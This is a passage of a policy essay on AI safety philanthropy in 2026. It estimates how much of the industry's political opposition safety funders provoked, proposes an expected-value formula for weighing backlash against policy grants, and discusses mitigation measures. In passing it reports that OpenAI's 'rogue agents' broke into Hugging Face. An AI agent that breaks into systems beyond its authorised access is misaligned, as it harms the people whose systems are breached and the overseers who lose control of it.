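The November 2026 votes on data centres show that AI would have become a political problem for the industry even without funding for AI safety policy. Voters across the country sided against data centres in almost every local ballot on them, and opponents talked mostly about electricity bills and water. People can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill without a think tank persuading them, which weakens David Sacks's earlier claim that billionaires' propaganda was to blame for Americans' dislike of AI.

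Their opponents still looked for hidden funders. House Republicans, for example, alleged Chinese links. Some of the industry's election money was also a response to these fights, since Leading the Future's newest super PAC backs candidates who support data centres.

### The case that companies would have fought regardless

Most of these fights involved liability. Companies objected to it in Brussels, Denver and Sacramento, though the proposals had very different sponsors. The possible cost of each provision is enough to predict which ones industry would attack.

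The federal effort to preempt state AI laws also suggests that AI rules would have met opposition without safety funding. Trump's executive order named only one state law, Colorado's, which had no obvious link to safety donors. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out the law again, although Colorado had already repealed it.

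Attacks on the donors also may not have won over many officials. While SB 1047 was pending, Air Street Press told other opponents of the bill to stop discussing safety advocates' motives. It argued that policymakers dismiss such talk as conspiracy theory, and that a campaigner who had to explain effective altruism to a regulator had already lost. Air Street Press opposed the bill itself and had no reason to protect its sponsors.

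### The case that funders made it worse

The same article contains the best evidence on the other side. It credits safety groups with turning a general fear of AI into concrete proposals, because officials alone would have struggled to picture the harm or know how to regulate it. If that is right, without the donors there might have been no bill like SB 1047 for several years, and industry would have had no such bill to organise against.

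That doesn't make donors responsible for the whole fight. If a company would have fought frontier rules in 2027, and donors caused the fight to start in 2024, they are responsible for three extra years of opposition. They also gained three more years to make their case and, in the end, SB 53. But starting early can also help opponents, who get to describe the issue first if they organise before the public has formed a view, and who keep lobbying after the first bill dies. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) described Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backing a campaign for a veto of New York's RAISE Act a year after the California fight.

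Donors also gave opponents an easier target than they would otherwise have had. The "woke AI" charge worked against a discrimination law but would have been odd against a law on bioweapons and cyberattacks. Opponents of such a law could instead attack effective altruism, a wealthy movement with unusual beliefs, a convicted donor and published grant lists. Air Street's advice about motives was sound for officials weighing a bill in 2024, but by September 2026 opponents were attacking effective altruism itself in appeals to the White House's own supporters.

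The opponents most likely to have joined because of the donors are those with no commercial stake: conservative activists who trace grants, a senator looking into Biden's advisers, and left-wing critics who distrust tech billionaires. Some people without one would have joined anyway. Free-market groups opposed Virginia's bill on principle, and many academics disliked what SB 1047 might do to open models. But the Bull Moose Project seems unlikely to have compiled a report on AI policy if it couldn't have included Coefficient Giving. Leading the Future's choice of Alex Bores as its target also suggests that the donors mattered, but it is weaker evidence because he was running in Manhattan, where a fight was sure to attract reporters.

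### A range for the attributable share

Any estimate of who did the damage rests on judgement. Suppose companies and trade groups trying to keep their own costs down account for 70% of the harm opponents have done to AI safety policy, and people moved by ideology, party loyalty or suspicion of the donors account for the other 30%.

The cases of Colorado, Virginia and the EU suggest that safety funders caused little of the commercial opposition to AI rules, perhaps 5% to 20%, mostly by making it happen sooner. They probably caused more of the ideological opposition. Their share of that could be as low as 30%, because Thierer and the Justice Department show that such opposition can arise without them, or as high as 80%, given the campaign against effective altruism.

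- Low estimate: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%
- High estimate: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%

Safety funders were plausibly responsible for between an eighth and two-fifths of the policy losses, which leaves most of the opposition to the industry's own interests. Their share of the harm to themselves and their grantees is higher, close to all of it. Ted Cruz's letters about Open Philanthropy's money, for example, could hardly have existed without that money.

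The weakest assumption is that the comparison bills were free of the safety movement's influence. Virginia's clearly was not, if the fight over SB 1047 sent venture capitalists into other states. Chamber of Progress was working against the California and Colorado bills in the same spring, and safety advocates supported the EU's rules. If these fights intensified one another, the funders partly caused the commercial opposition that looks independent. Doubling the upper figure for the commercial part to 40% would raise the high estimate to 52%, which would attribute more than half of the losses to the funders.

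## Estimating the cost of backlash before making a grant

Safety funders together may cause between an eighth and two-fifths of the policy losses from opposition. A funder deciding whether to back a particular campaign also needs to know how large those losses could be and what the campaign might win. Few funders seem to quantify this. In a 2022 discussion, *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, a commenter familiar with how at least three effective altruism funders worked complained that they judged the risks of policy projects on a "holistic and qualitative basis" and almost never considered the risk of doing nothing. Asya Bergal, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same movement, replied that a quantified analysis of every application would be nice but that the fund had limited time.

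### The formula

The expected gain from a policy grant is Δp × V, where Δp is the increase in the policy's chance of passing and V is the value of its passing. If a grant raises a bill's chances from 10% to 15%, Δp is 0.05.

The expected cost of backlash is q × a × (L + R):

- q is the chance that opponents mobilise.
- a is the attributable share of the resulting loss.
- L is the loss to later policies, for example because opponents stay organised and weaken the next bill.
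- R is the damage to other grantees, such as legal bills, lost access to officials or a worse reputation.

The grant's net value is therefore

Δp × V − q × a × (L + R).

V, L and R can be in lives, dollars or arbitrary points, as long as all three use the same unit. A positive result does not yet justify the grant, because the money could do more good elsewhere. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022) estimated that a policy programme on which Open Philanthropy had spent $200 million did distinctly less good than giving to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor people, or to the Against Malaria Foundation.

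The defeat of the target bill does not belong in L, because Δp already includes it. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing without the grant. The campaign would raise this to 20%, but the opponents it provokes bring it back down to 15%. Δp is then 0.05, which already reflects the five points lost to opponents. A funder who also lists the bill's possible defeat as a harm from backlash subtracts those five points twice. For SB 1047, Newsom's veto belongs in Δp, and only effects on other bills belong in L.

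V is also hard to estimate because a similar law might have passed later anyway. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, studied more than 800 state policies that American voters decided in close referendums since 1900. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Groups that estimate the value of campaigns had typically assumed that a win gained about five extra years of the policy, but Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least a hundred.

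AI laws are unlikely to stay useful for a century, because their computing thresholds will go out of date. Freitas-Groff also found signs that a win matters less where politicians can bargain over the details, since policies that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. SB 53 followed SB 1047 in much this way. A funder who counted a century of benefits from a frontier AI bill would greatly overstate V.

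### A worked example

Suppose a funder values the passage of a state AI safety bill at 100 points and thinks a grant would raise its chances by 5 percentage points. Opponents have a 60% chance of mobilising. If they do, later policies lose 10 points and other grantees lose 5, and a quarter of that harm would be due to the funder.

- Gain: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- Cost: 0.6 × 0.25 × (10 + 5) = 2.25
- Net: 5 − 2.25 = 2.75

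The grant is worth making if no other use of the money would do more good. It would break even if the attributable share were 5 / (0.6 × 15), or about 0.56. A funder who counted the bill's possible defeat twice, as in the case above, would subtract another 5 points, get −2.25, and reject a good grant.

High stakes alone don't justify a grant. Open Philanthropy argued from high stakes when it funded California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. It valued each new home in coastal California in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even a very small improvement in the state's chances of building the millions it needs would make the grant highly cost-effective. This reasoning works if backlash can do little damage. But if an AI safety law is worth a thousand times more than the funder first thought, later AI safety laws and the work of other grantees are probably worth a thousand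 times more too. V, L and R then all grow by the same factor, and the grant in the example still has to raise the bill's chances by at least 2.25 percentage points to break even.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows what happens to the net value of 2.75 when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Value in the example | Net if halved | Net if doubled | Break-even value |
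|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δp | 0.05 | 0.25 | 7.75 | 0.0225 |
| V | 100 | 0.25 | 7.75 | 45 |
| q | 0.6 | 3.88 | 1.25 (at the maximum of 1) | None |
| a | 0.25 | 3.88 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| L | 10 | 3.50 | 1.25 | 28.3 |
| R | 5 | 3.13 | 2.00 | 23.3 |

Δp matters most, and it is also the input funders are most likely to exaggerate. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Kang modelled how groups of companies decide what to spend for or against each policy, and estimated that a group would have had to spend at least $3 million to shift a policy's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody else lobbied. In the model, rival groups cancelled about a fifth of each other's effect, and all the lobbying together moved the average policy's chance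 by only 0.05 percentage points, a hundredth of the change in the example.

If the grant in the example achieved only the 1.2 points, its gain would be 1.2 and its net value −1.05. That may be too pessimistic for a state AI bill. Most of the energy policies Kang studied never got out of committee, and a bill close to a vote is probably easier to influence. A small grant may also provoke less opposition than a large one. But a claim that a few million dollars will add 5 points to a bill's chances needs an explanation of why the money would achieve so much more than the energy industry's spending did.

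The energy companies still earned an average return of at least 137% on their lobbying, because a policy was worth more than $500 million to the average group. But a philanthropist is supposed to count the harm a campaign does to other people, which a company can ignore.

Raising the attributable share from 12.5% to 38%, the range for all safety funders, lowers the example's net value from 3.88 to 1.58, which is still positive. One grant would usually account for a smaller share, because the range covers years of work by many donors.

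However, *a* should not be a single value, because the funder's share differs greatly between L and R. Funders probably caused a minority of the opposition to AI laws, but they caused almost all of the harm to their own grantees. If the share stays at 0.25 for L but is 1 for R, the cost becomes 0.6 × (0.25 × 10 + 1 × 5) = 4.5, and the net value drops to 0.5. If the share for L is instead 0.38, the cost is 5.28 and the grant does harm on average. A funder should therefore estimate the two shares separately, particularly when its grantees could easily become targets.

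Multiplying averages can also understate the cost, since opponents are most likely to mobilise when they can do the most damage. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be calm, with q at 0.3 and L + R at 5, or hostile, with q at 0.9 and L + R at 25. The averages are 0.6 and 15, as in the example. But with *a* at 0.25, the cost is 0.375 in the calm climate and 5.625 in the hostile one. The average cost is therefore 3, a third more than the 2.25 in the example.

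### Costs that other people pay

Much of the harm from backlash falls on people who had no part in the decision to make the grant. After 1969, foundations that had never paid for voter registration had to follow rules that the Ford Foundation's grants had helped provoke. A funder usually hears when its own grantees receive subpoenas, but it may never learn that a legislator stopped meeting with a group it does not fund.

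Suppose the funder counts only a third of the cost in the example, 0.75 instead of 2.25. It then estimates the grant's net benefit at 4.25 instead of 2.75. The grant is worth making either way, so the mistake does no harm. But for a weaker campaign with a Δp of 0.015, the gain is 1.5, and the funder expects a net benefit of 0.75 when the true result is a net loss of 0.75. The funder will mistake a net loss for a net benefit whenever Δp lies between 0.0075 and 0.0225.

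Bergal listed four ways projects that deal with policymakers can do harm. They can push bad policies, make an issue partisan, or give officials a poor impression of everyone who shares the project's concerns. They can also "take up the space", so that later groups feel they must work through the existing project or stay away. Bergal said she had seen this happen to other projects. An estimate of the harm a grant could do should include this last effect, even though it can happen when nobody opposes the project.

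Because a badly run project can damage others, Bergal regarded people already working in policy as "genuine stakeholders" and relied heavily on their advice about borderline grants. She also found that they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so a funder's choice of advisers can determine whether it makes a grant. It helps to ask advisers for numbers as well as a yes or no, because one who puts R at 5 and another who puts it at 25 can then argue about what each expects to happen. A funder should also be suspicious of its own optimism if others have turned the project down, because when several actors decide independently, the most optimistic one tends to go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

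### Grants that fail together

A funder that assesses each grant separately can miss the risk that one scandal will damage all of them. Suppose it supports five advocacy groups, each with a 20% chance of losing its credibility. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five lose it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If the only risk is a scandal involving their shared funder that would discredit them all, the chance is one in five. On average the funder loses one group in either case. But losing all five is probably much more than five times as bad as losing one, because nobody would be left to brief legislators or defend the laws already passed.

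Bankman-Fried's fall was a shock of this kind, and so was the September 2026 campaign against effective altruism. Donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees could make the problem worse. Leicht observes in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, most of which think alike about tactics. New donors who want quick results would have to fund these few groups, which could overextend themselves on one political bet and provoke a strong backlash.

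R also rises with the number of grantees that opponents can connect to the funder. If each of 50 grantees loses 0.1 points when opponents attack the funder, R is 5, as in the example. With 200 grantees, R would be 20, and the backlash cost of the same grant would double to 4.5. A large foundation can therefore be the wrong donor for a campaign that a small one could safely support.

Adding up separate estimates for each grant can overstate the cost of backlash. If ten grants support the same bill, the same loss to later policies should be counted only once. It is better to estimate the expected harm from making all the grants rather than none, and then how much each one adds. The tenth grant to a network that newspapers have already mapped probably adds little risk, whereas the first grant to connect a previously unsuspected group to the funder may add a lot.

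### Whether opposition harms later policies

L is the hardest input to estimate because even its sign is uncertain. *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, which Leicht wrote soon after Newsom's decision, made the case for a large loss. It argued that SB 1047 was the easiest fight safety advocates would ever have, because they had been well organised beforehand and their opponents had not. Opponents would now be ready as soon as anyone proposed a bill. Leicht added that policymakers abroad might conclude that if even California would not pass a modest safety law, the case for one must be weak. Leicht also argued that computing thresholds had become "politically damaged goods" because Newsom had criticised them.

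Two years later, the prediction about organised opponents looks right, since Leading the Future was ready to attack the RAISE Act's author as soon as he ran for Congress. But California and New York both later used thresholds, so the prediction about those looks wrong. Opponents became stronger after SB 1047, but they did not stop the next bills from passing.

Part of the reason is that the veto of SB 1047 led to the expert report behind SB 53. Anthropic cited the lessons of SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53, and preferred the new bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the old one.

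If a fight leads to a better result for later policies, L is negative. With L at −10 and everything else as in the example, L + R is −5, the cost becomes −0.75, and the grant's net value is 5.75. A value of 10 for L could be an average of two very different outcomes, such as an even chance of 30 or −10. The grant's net value would then be −0.25 if L is 30 and 5.75 if L is −10.

SB 53 is only a partial example, because it passed only after advocates gave up much of what they wanted. Winshell points out that companies may black out trade secrets in their published safety plans, and that the government has no authority to check what they have removed. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have seen the full plans. Whether L was negative depends on which law California would have passed in 2025 if nobody had proposed SB 1047. If it would have passed none, the fight over SB 1047 helped. If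 it would have passed something like SB 53 anyway, the fight created new opponents and gained little.

Research on other defeats gives some reason for optimism. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines 1,640 votes that American towns and cities held on whether to pay for preserving open land. It compares places where the first proposal narrowly failed with places where it narrowly passed. Chance largely decides such close results, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The places where it narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more votes and passed about 0.28 more proposals than the others. A second attempt succeeded about half the time.

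Voters seemed to respond well when campaigners changed a proposal, but campaigners who lost did not revise their proposals in any consistent way, which suggests that some missed an easy improvement. These results don't imply that a defeated AI bill has an even chance next time, because few industries would spend millions to stop a town buying a farm. The votes show what happens after a defeat when opponents don't stay organised.

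Opposition can also help by drawing attention to an issue. A week before the primary, Bores (2026) argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that the result would show every other politician whether anyone could check AI at all. By that reasoning, his defeat should have frightened legislators and made L large. After losing, he instead stressed the attention that the spending had brought to AI. Both effects could be real. But almost any defeat attracts some attention, so a funder should set L below zero only if it can say in advance which later policy would gain and how.

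### Where the numbers could come from

Researchers have measured the effect of opposition on one important bill. The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, but it failed in 2010. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* describes how Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated what lobbying did to its chances:

1. They took the bill's chances from a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would pass. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that this market operated in 2009 and 2010.
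2. They looked at how companies' share prices moved when the odds changed. A company whose shares fell as the bill became more likely to pass was an expected loser.
3. They compared each company's expected gain or loss with what it had spent on lobbying, and used a model of the contest to work out the effect of all the lobbying together.

Lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying, but those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode valued the 13-point drop at $60 billion in climate damage, which implies that V, the value of passing the bill, was about $460 billion.

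For a funder, those 13 points belong in Δp because they concern the bill itself. They are also a reason not to assume that equal spending will cancel out the opposition. The method needs an active prediction market and many publicly traded companies with a stake in the bill. Some of the companies that AI rules cover are now publicly traded, but many of the rules' strongest opponents, such as venture capital firms and start-ups, are not.

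Where there is no market, a funder can ask forecasters how likely the bill is to pass with the grant and without it. The difference between the two answers is a poor estimate of Δp. If each answer is typically off by 5 percentage points and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by about 7, which is more than the effect in the example. Asking the same people both questions helps, because an error that affects both answers equally cancels out.

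Forecasters are more useful for estimating q, because it depends on events that people can check afterwards. They could estimate the chance that a group will spend more than $5 million against the bill within a year, or that a congressional committee will write to the funder. Past cases can provide a starting point. All five AI measures in the comparison of laws with and without safety money met organised opposition, so 0.6 is too low for a bill that imposes liability on large companies. Setting q to 1 would reduce the example's net value to 1.25. For a research report that proposes no law, 0.05 might be too high.

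Recent cases can mislead because backlash may take time to appear. In the 2022 discussion, the commenter who criticised funders' caution noted that Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress that year had barely politicised concern for the long-term future, even though two of the largest Democratic donors had supported it. That was encouraging, but only a few months had passed, and Flynn had lost the primary, which gave the other party little reason to organise.

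Opponents' statements are good evidence of what they object to. Complaints about cost and liability, such as those companies made about the EU's AI Act, suggest a high *q* and a low *a*. Statements that blame donors warrant more scepticism. Adam Kovacevich's claim that the industry's super PAC was a response to Anthropic would imply a high *a*, but he represents a trade group whose members are paying for the fight, which gives it an interest in blaming the other side.

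### The objection that the numbers are invented

A critic could say that the formula only makes guesses look rigorous. The inputs in the example are invented, and a funder who wanted to make the grant could easily choose values to justify it. Reasonable people could also disagree about the inputs enough to reverse the answer, without choosing absurd values. With Δp at 0.02, q at 0.9, *a* at 0.38, L at 20 and R at 10, the grant has a net value of about −8.3. With Δp at 0.08, q at 0.4, *a* at 0.125, L at 0 and R at 2, the net value is 7.9.

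Funders can only estimate the harms they have thought of. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the essay on hits-based giving, as saying that people will always tend to "overestimate how robustly good our actions are". He puts the odds that his own work does good at worse than 51 to 49. The list includes bad regulation, political polarisation and activists who turn people against their cause. Its author is about 60% confident that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but holds that view very loosely. A commenter added that the known effects are a tiny, biased sample of all the effects, so even a favourable balance among them proves little.

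This is a good reason to distrust a small positive result, but a weaker reason not to calculate one. A funder who relies on a general impression has still made a judgement about each input, but nobody else can see those judgements. Unknown effects could also be good. The commenter's argument applies to refusing the grant as well, since the consequences of doing nothing are no easier to list.

Break-even values avoid some of the false precision. A funder may not know whether *a* is 0.2 or 0.4, but it can often tell whether *a* is above 0.56. If every plausible value of an input leads to the same decision, the funder doesn't need a more exact estimate of it. In the example, q never changes the decision by itself, so refining the estimate of Δp would be a better use of time.

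Written estimates also let a funder discover its mistakes. Sempere criticised the criminal justice programme partly because Open Philanthropy could have realised sooner that the area was unpromising and acted on it. Sempere admitted to dwelling on the negatives, and the comparison depends on how one values time in prison against other suffering. But a funder that recorded an expected Δp and L for each grant could check them after two or three years, and outsiders could challenge the inputs instead of the funder's motives.

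Bergal's point about time is fair for small or quiet grants. For a research report with q at 0.02 and the other inputs as in the example, the expected cost is 0.075 points, too little to justify a day of analysis. A multimillion-dollar campaign for a bill that the largest AI companies oppose deserves much more.

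## Ways to reduce backlash and what caution costs

A funder that expects backlash to cancel much of a grant's benefit can change how it gives the money, who receives it or what the recipients campaign for, instead of turning the grant down.

| Measure | Step it weakens | What the funder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish grants and conflicts of interest | Accusation | Privacy, and donors who insist on it |
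| Fund people in both parties | Countermobilisation | The comfort of funding only people it agrees with |
| Keep fellowships apart from advocacy | Visible link between the money and a policy | Fellows who work on its main subject |
| Let groups with members lead | Accusation | Control of the message |
| Back narrower bills | Countermobilisation | Part of the protection the law would give |
| Stay out of elections | Countermobilisation | A way to defend friendly legislators |

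Narrowing a bill is the only one of these measures that gives companies much less reason to fight it. Most of the others respond to people who object to the donor. Those people probably cause less than half of the damage to policy but nearly all of the damage to grantees.

### Publishing grants and conflicts of interest

Announcing a grant prevents critics from exposing it as a secret later, but it also gives them material. In an article about Horizon's fellows, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, used Open Philanthropy's website to name Open Philanthropy's backers. It used OpenSecrets, a public database of political donations, to show that those backers gave overwhelmingly to Democrats.

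Conflicts of interest are harder to defend than grants. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) put Good Ventures' Anthropic shares at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He concluded that METR, which tests AI models, was "on Anthropic's payroll". That is wrong, since a foundation's shares are not a salary, and the holding alone doesn't show that METR has softened any finding. But the conflict is real, because groups that depend on Good Ventures gain when Anthropic does. On Bass's figures, the minimum giving from these shares under the 5% payout rule would have risen from $25 million to $385 million.

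TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. If AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies shrinks. Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, and an opponent could point out that Redwood's main backers profit when a rival of Anthropic looks bad. Selling the shares would reduce both problems more than disclosing the holdings would.

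Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Public First's anonymous donors show. Nobody seems to have measured whether open funders are attacked less than secretive ones, so the case for disclosure rests mostly on fairness to the public and on avoiding worse publicity if the funding is revealed later.

### Funding people in both parties

When a cause has supporters in both parties, fewer politicians have a reason to oppose it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient Giving's US AI policy grants until 2026, has acknowledged that most people in the field lean left, and called work with conservatives especially urgent. Posting as lukeprog, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. His team recommended those projects to other donors.

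Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the same community, replied that this gave groups a strong reason to avoid working with the right. Muehlhauser answered that money was available, perhaps tens of millions of dollars, but that years of searching had turned up few good projects. Both could be right, because people are less likely to start a conservative safety group if they expect the largest funder to turn them down, and the funder then sees few to support.

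Hiring Republicans can fail to reduce backlash when opponents call the hires "cover", as the Bull Moose Project did. Staff can also undo the benefit with their own politics. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends that safety groups take no position on anything except AI and that their public figures keep other causes to themselves. It cites climate change as a warning, since the issue became partisan despite a message meant for everyone, partly because industries worked to make it look left-wing. The Foundation for Freedom Online later attacked METR by citing its chief executive's support for open borders, which is unrelated to METR's work testing AI models.

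One commenter on the essay objected that wariness of the left had done harm because it led safety-minded people to join AI companies instead of a movement opposed to them. That may be true of some people, but any bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate.

### Keeping fellowships apart from advocacy

A funder that pays for both fellows and campaigns on the same subject encourages people to see the fellows as part of the campaign. Coefficient Giving made this easy with its call for AI governance proposals, which offered grants for both policy development and training and gave the Horizon fellowship as an example of the training. Every grant was supposed to help reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

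The funder could leave fellowships to donors who don't fund campaigns, or support programmes that recruit generalists. TechCongress recruits generalists and has drawn less criticism than Horizon, although it is also older and has different backers. Its fellows may know less about AI, the expertise that offices most need. Giving through an intermediary is a weaker solution, because David Skaggs saw Horizon's role as an attempt to hide the donor.

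### Letting groups with members lead

Legislators listen to groups that speak for voters. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) attributed the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws partly to opposition that looked genuine. He reported that senior administration officials were already tracking safety funding and dismissing advice they could link to the main donors. He recommended narrow groups such as Encode, which speaks for young people, and suggested others for workers or artists worried about copyright.

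The measure fails if the donor creates the members. Prominent Trump loyalists supported Humans First, but critics still called it a front because it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. A donor can check whether a group existed before the grant and would carry on without it.

Some donors are trying to learn what the public wants before offering it a message. Humanity AI, a newer coalition of donors, is giving $3 million to a project that will host discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. This addresses the complaint that nobody consulted the public, but the participants may worry more about other issues than about catastrophe.

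### Backing narrower bills

California's SB 53 is the best evidence that narrowing a bill reduces backlash, since it passed a year after Newsom vetoed a broader bill. But Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094 even though it was narrower than Colorado's bill. A narrow bill still has opponents if it puts costs on thousands of small firms.

Narrowing a bill also makes passing it less valuable. In the worked example of the estimation formula, if narrowing halved both the bill's value and the chance of opposition, the grant would have to raise the bill's chance of passing by 7.75 percentage points, instead of 5, to be equally good value. SB 53 may well have met that test. But one result of narrowing it was that the state had no right to a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

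### Staying out of elections

Private foundations can't support candidates, so this measure mostly concerns the people who fund them. The Daily Caller News Foundation used Moskovitz and Tuna's personal political donations, not their foundation's grants, to make Horizon look partisan. In 2024, Moskovitz named "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as a non-financial burden of his giving.

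Leicht argued in *The Flood*, written after the Bores primary, that AI money turns any race it enters into a fight about AI. He said congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand, and that donors disliked paying for an escalating contest. But candidates in both parties later called for stricter rules. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the industry's super PAC had raised nothing in the third quarter and that safety groups had become a major source of campaign money.

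If safety donors had stayed out, Leading the Future would have attacked Bores unopposed, so the early spending probably bought some protection. That doesn't mean later spending, such as the nineteenth million dollars, bought any more.

### Does the safety movement provoke resistance by seeking power?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favors people who share its worries when hiring and making grants. Ngo thinks it does this more than other advocacy groups do because it values effectiveness, feels that time is short, and focuses on elites.

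Ngo argued that the world has strong defences against power-seeking. Outsiders know that people often invent good reasons for seeking power, so they ignore the reasons and look at who would gain. A sincere donor can therefore provoke the same reaction as a cynical one. Ngo expected power struggles to get harder as AI grew more important and more skilled competitors joined in. He recommended informing the public, preventing concentrations of power, and backing competent officials whether or not they already worried about AI.

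Much of this fits what happened. Open Philanthropy advertised for fellows who shared its interests, and critics judged the fellowship by its funding. Skilled political operators arrived on both sides. But companies also attacked laws in Colorado and Brussels that safety donors had little or no part in, so the community's behaviour can't explain most of the opposition.

Ngo said that most big companies, especially AI developers, also seek power, and that this is a big reason for the public's hostility to them. Events in 2026 fit that view. For example, Democratic campaign staff asked their party to refuse Leading the Future's money. People seem to resist visible attempts to buy influence, whichever side makes them.

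He also warned that avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself, a point funders tend to forget. Horizon's steady growth after the Politico articles supports his claim.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It wanted Congress to license advanced AI, but it also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. According to a former employee, three offices accepted changes that made their bills safer.

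Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued that funders underfund advocacy. He counted three researchers for every advocate in AI governance and estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Research achieves little if nobody brings it to that aide. Funders shared Asya Bergal's worries that a weak group would crowd out better ones or make the issue partisan.

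Green-Lowe responded to the worry about partisanship by saying that bipartisan advocacy is harmless. He blamed the movement's trouble with Republicans on its support for President Biden's executive order, which only one party backed. He said groups should have insisted on sponsors from both parties and, if refused, accepted that instead of going around Congress.

The record supports him on the order, which Trump soon revoked. Green-Lowe also said that the Republican aides he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, and several Republicans have since proposed strict AI rules. But "harmless" is an overstatement. Critics have still accused bipartisan groups of being fronts, and a bad meeting can use up a 20-minute slot with an aide from either party.

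His complaint about money is harder to judge from one closure. The former employee, who otherwise agreed with him, acknowledged that the group had hired too quickly and two founding staff had left early over its direction. People who knew the funders said these mistakes mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group several times, and the fund gave about a tenth of its 2025 round to four other advocacy groups. A year later, Public First had raised more than $80 million. Money for politics was no longer scarce, but most of it came too late for the Center for AI Policy. An election fund also doesn't replace a group that explains draft bills to congressional staff.

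### Should safety advocates build a popular movement?

Leicht thinks a mass movement would make backlash worse. Few people will march to change technical rules, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those causes could take over. Opponents could dismiss even spontaneous support as paid for by donors. They could also blame every safety group for the worst behaviour of any activist, especially if the groups shared a funder.

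Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the opposite case. Alex McCoy of Humans First told the magazine that the movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people who have power of their own. On this view, the movement spent years in private meetings and left the public's anger to populists and lobbyists.

Events give each side something:

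- In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a video producer, to reach the public. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he called burning down AI labs a "proper reaction". Sherman said he regretted the wording.
- In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man whom police arrested had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack.
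- Child-safety groups, musicians and populists helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, which safety groups could hardly have done alone.

The first two are the kind of association Leicht feared, but they don't appear to have reduced public support much. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites polls from that September in which 60% of voters believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

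The allies did want something in return, as became clear in June 2026. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill of nearly 300 pages that would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law. In exchange, it would have overridden many other state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group linked to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads attacked the preemption of state laws without mentioning the safety rules.

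Leicht liked the draft and admitted that it would probably have failed anyway. Holding out for better terms was also a reasonable bet, since Democrats won Congress five months later. But a broad coalition can block a law more easily than it can make the bargain needed to pass one, because allies who join to stop preemption will not easily accept it in return for rules on bioweapons.

Quiet work has a better record of producing rules. Muehlhauser credits most concrete progress, including chip export controls and the companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years. But he also called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action, and quiet work does little to build that will. A new president can easily undo a policy that few voters know about, as happened with Biden's executive order on AI.

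### What funders have said and done

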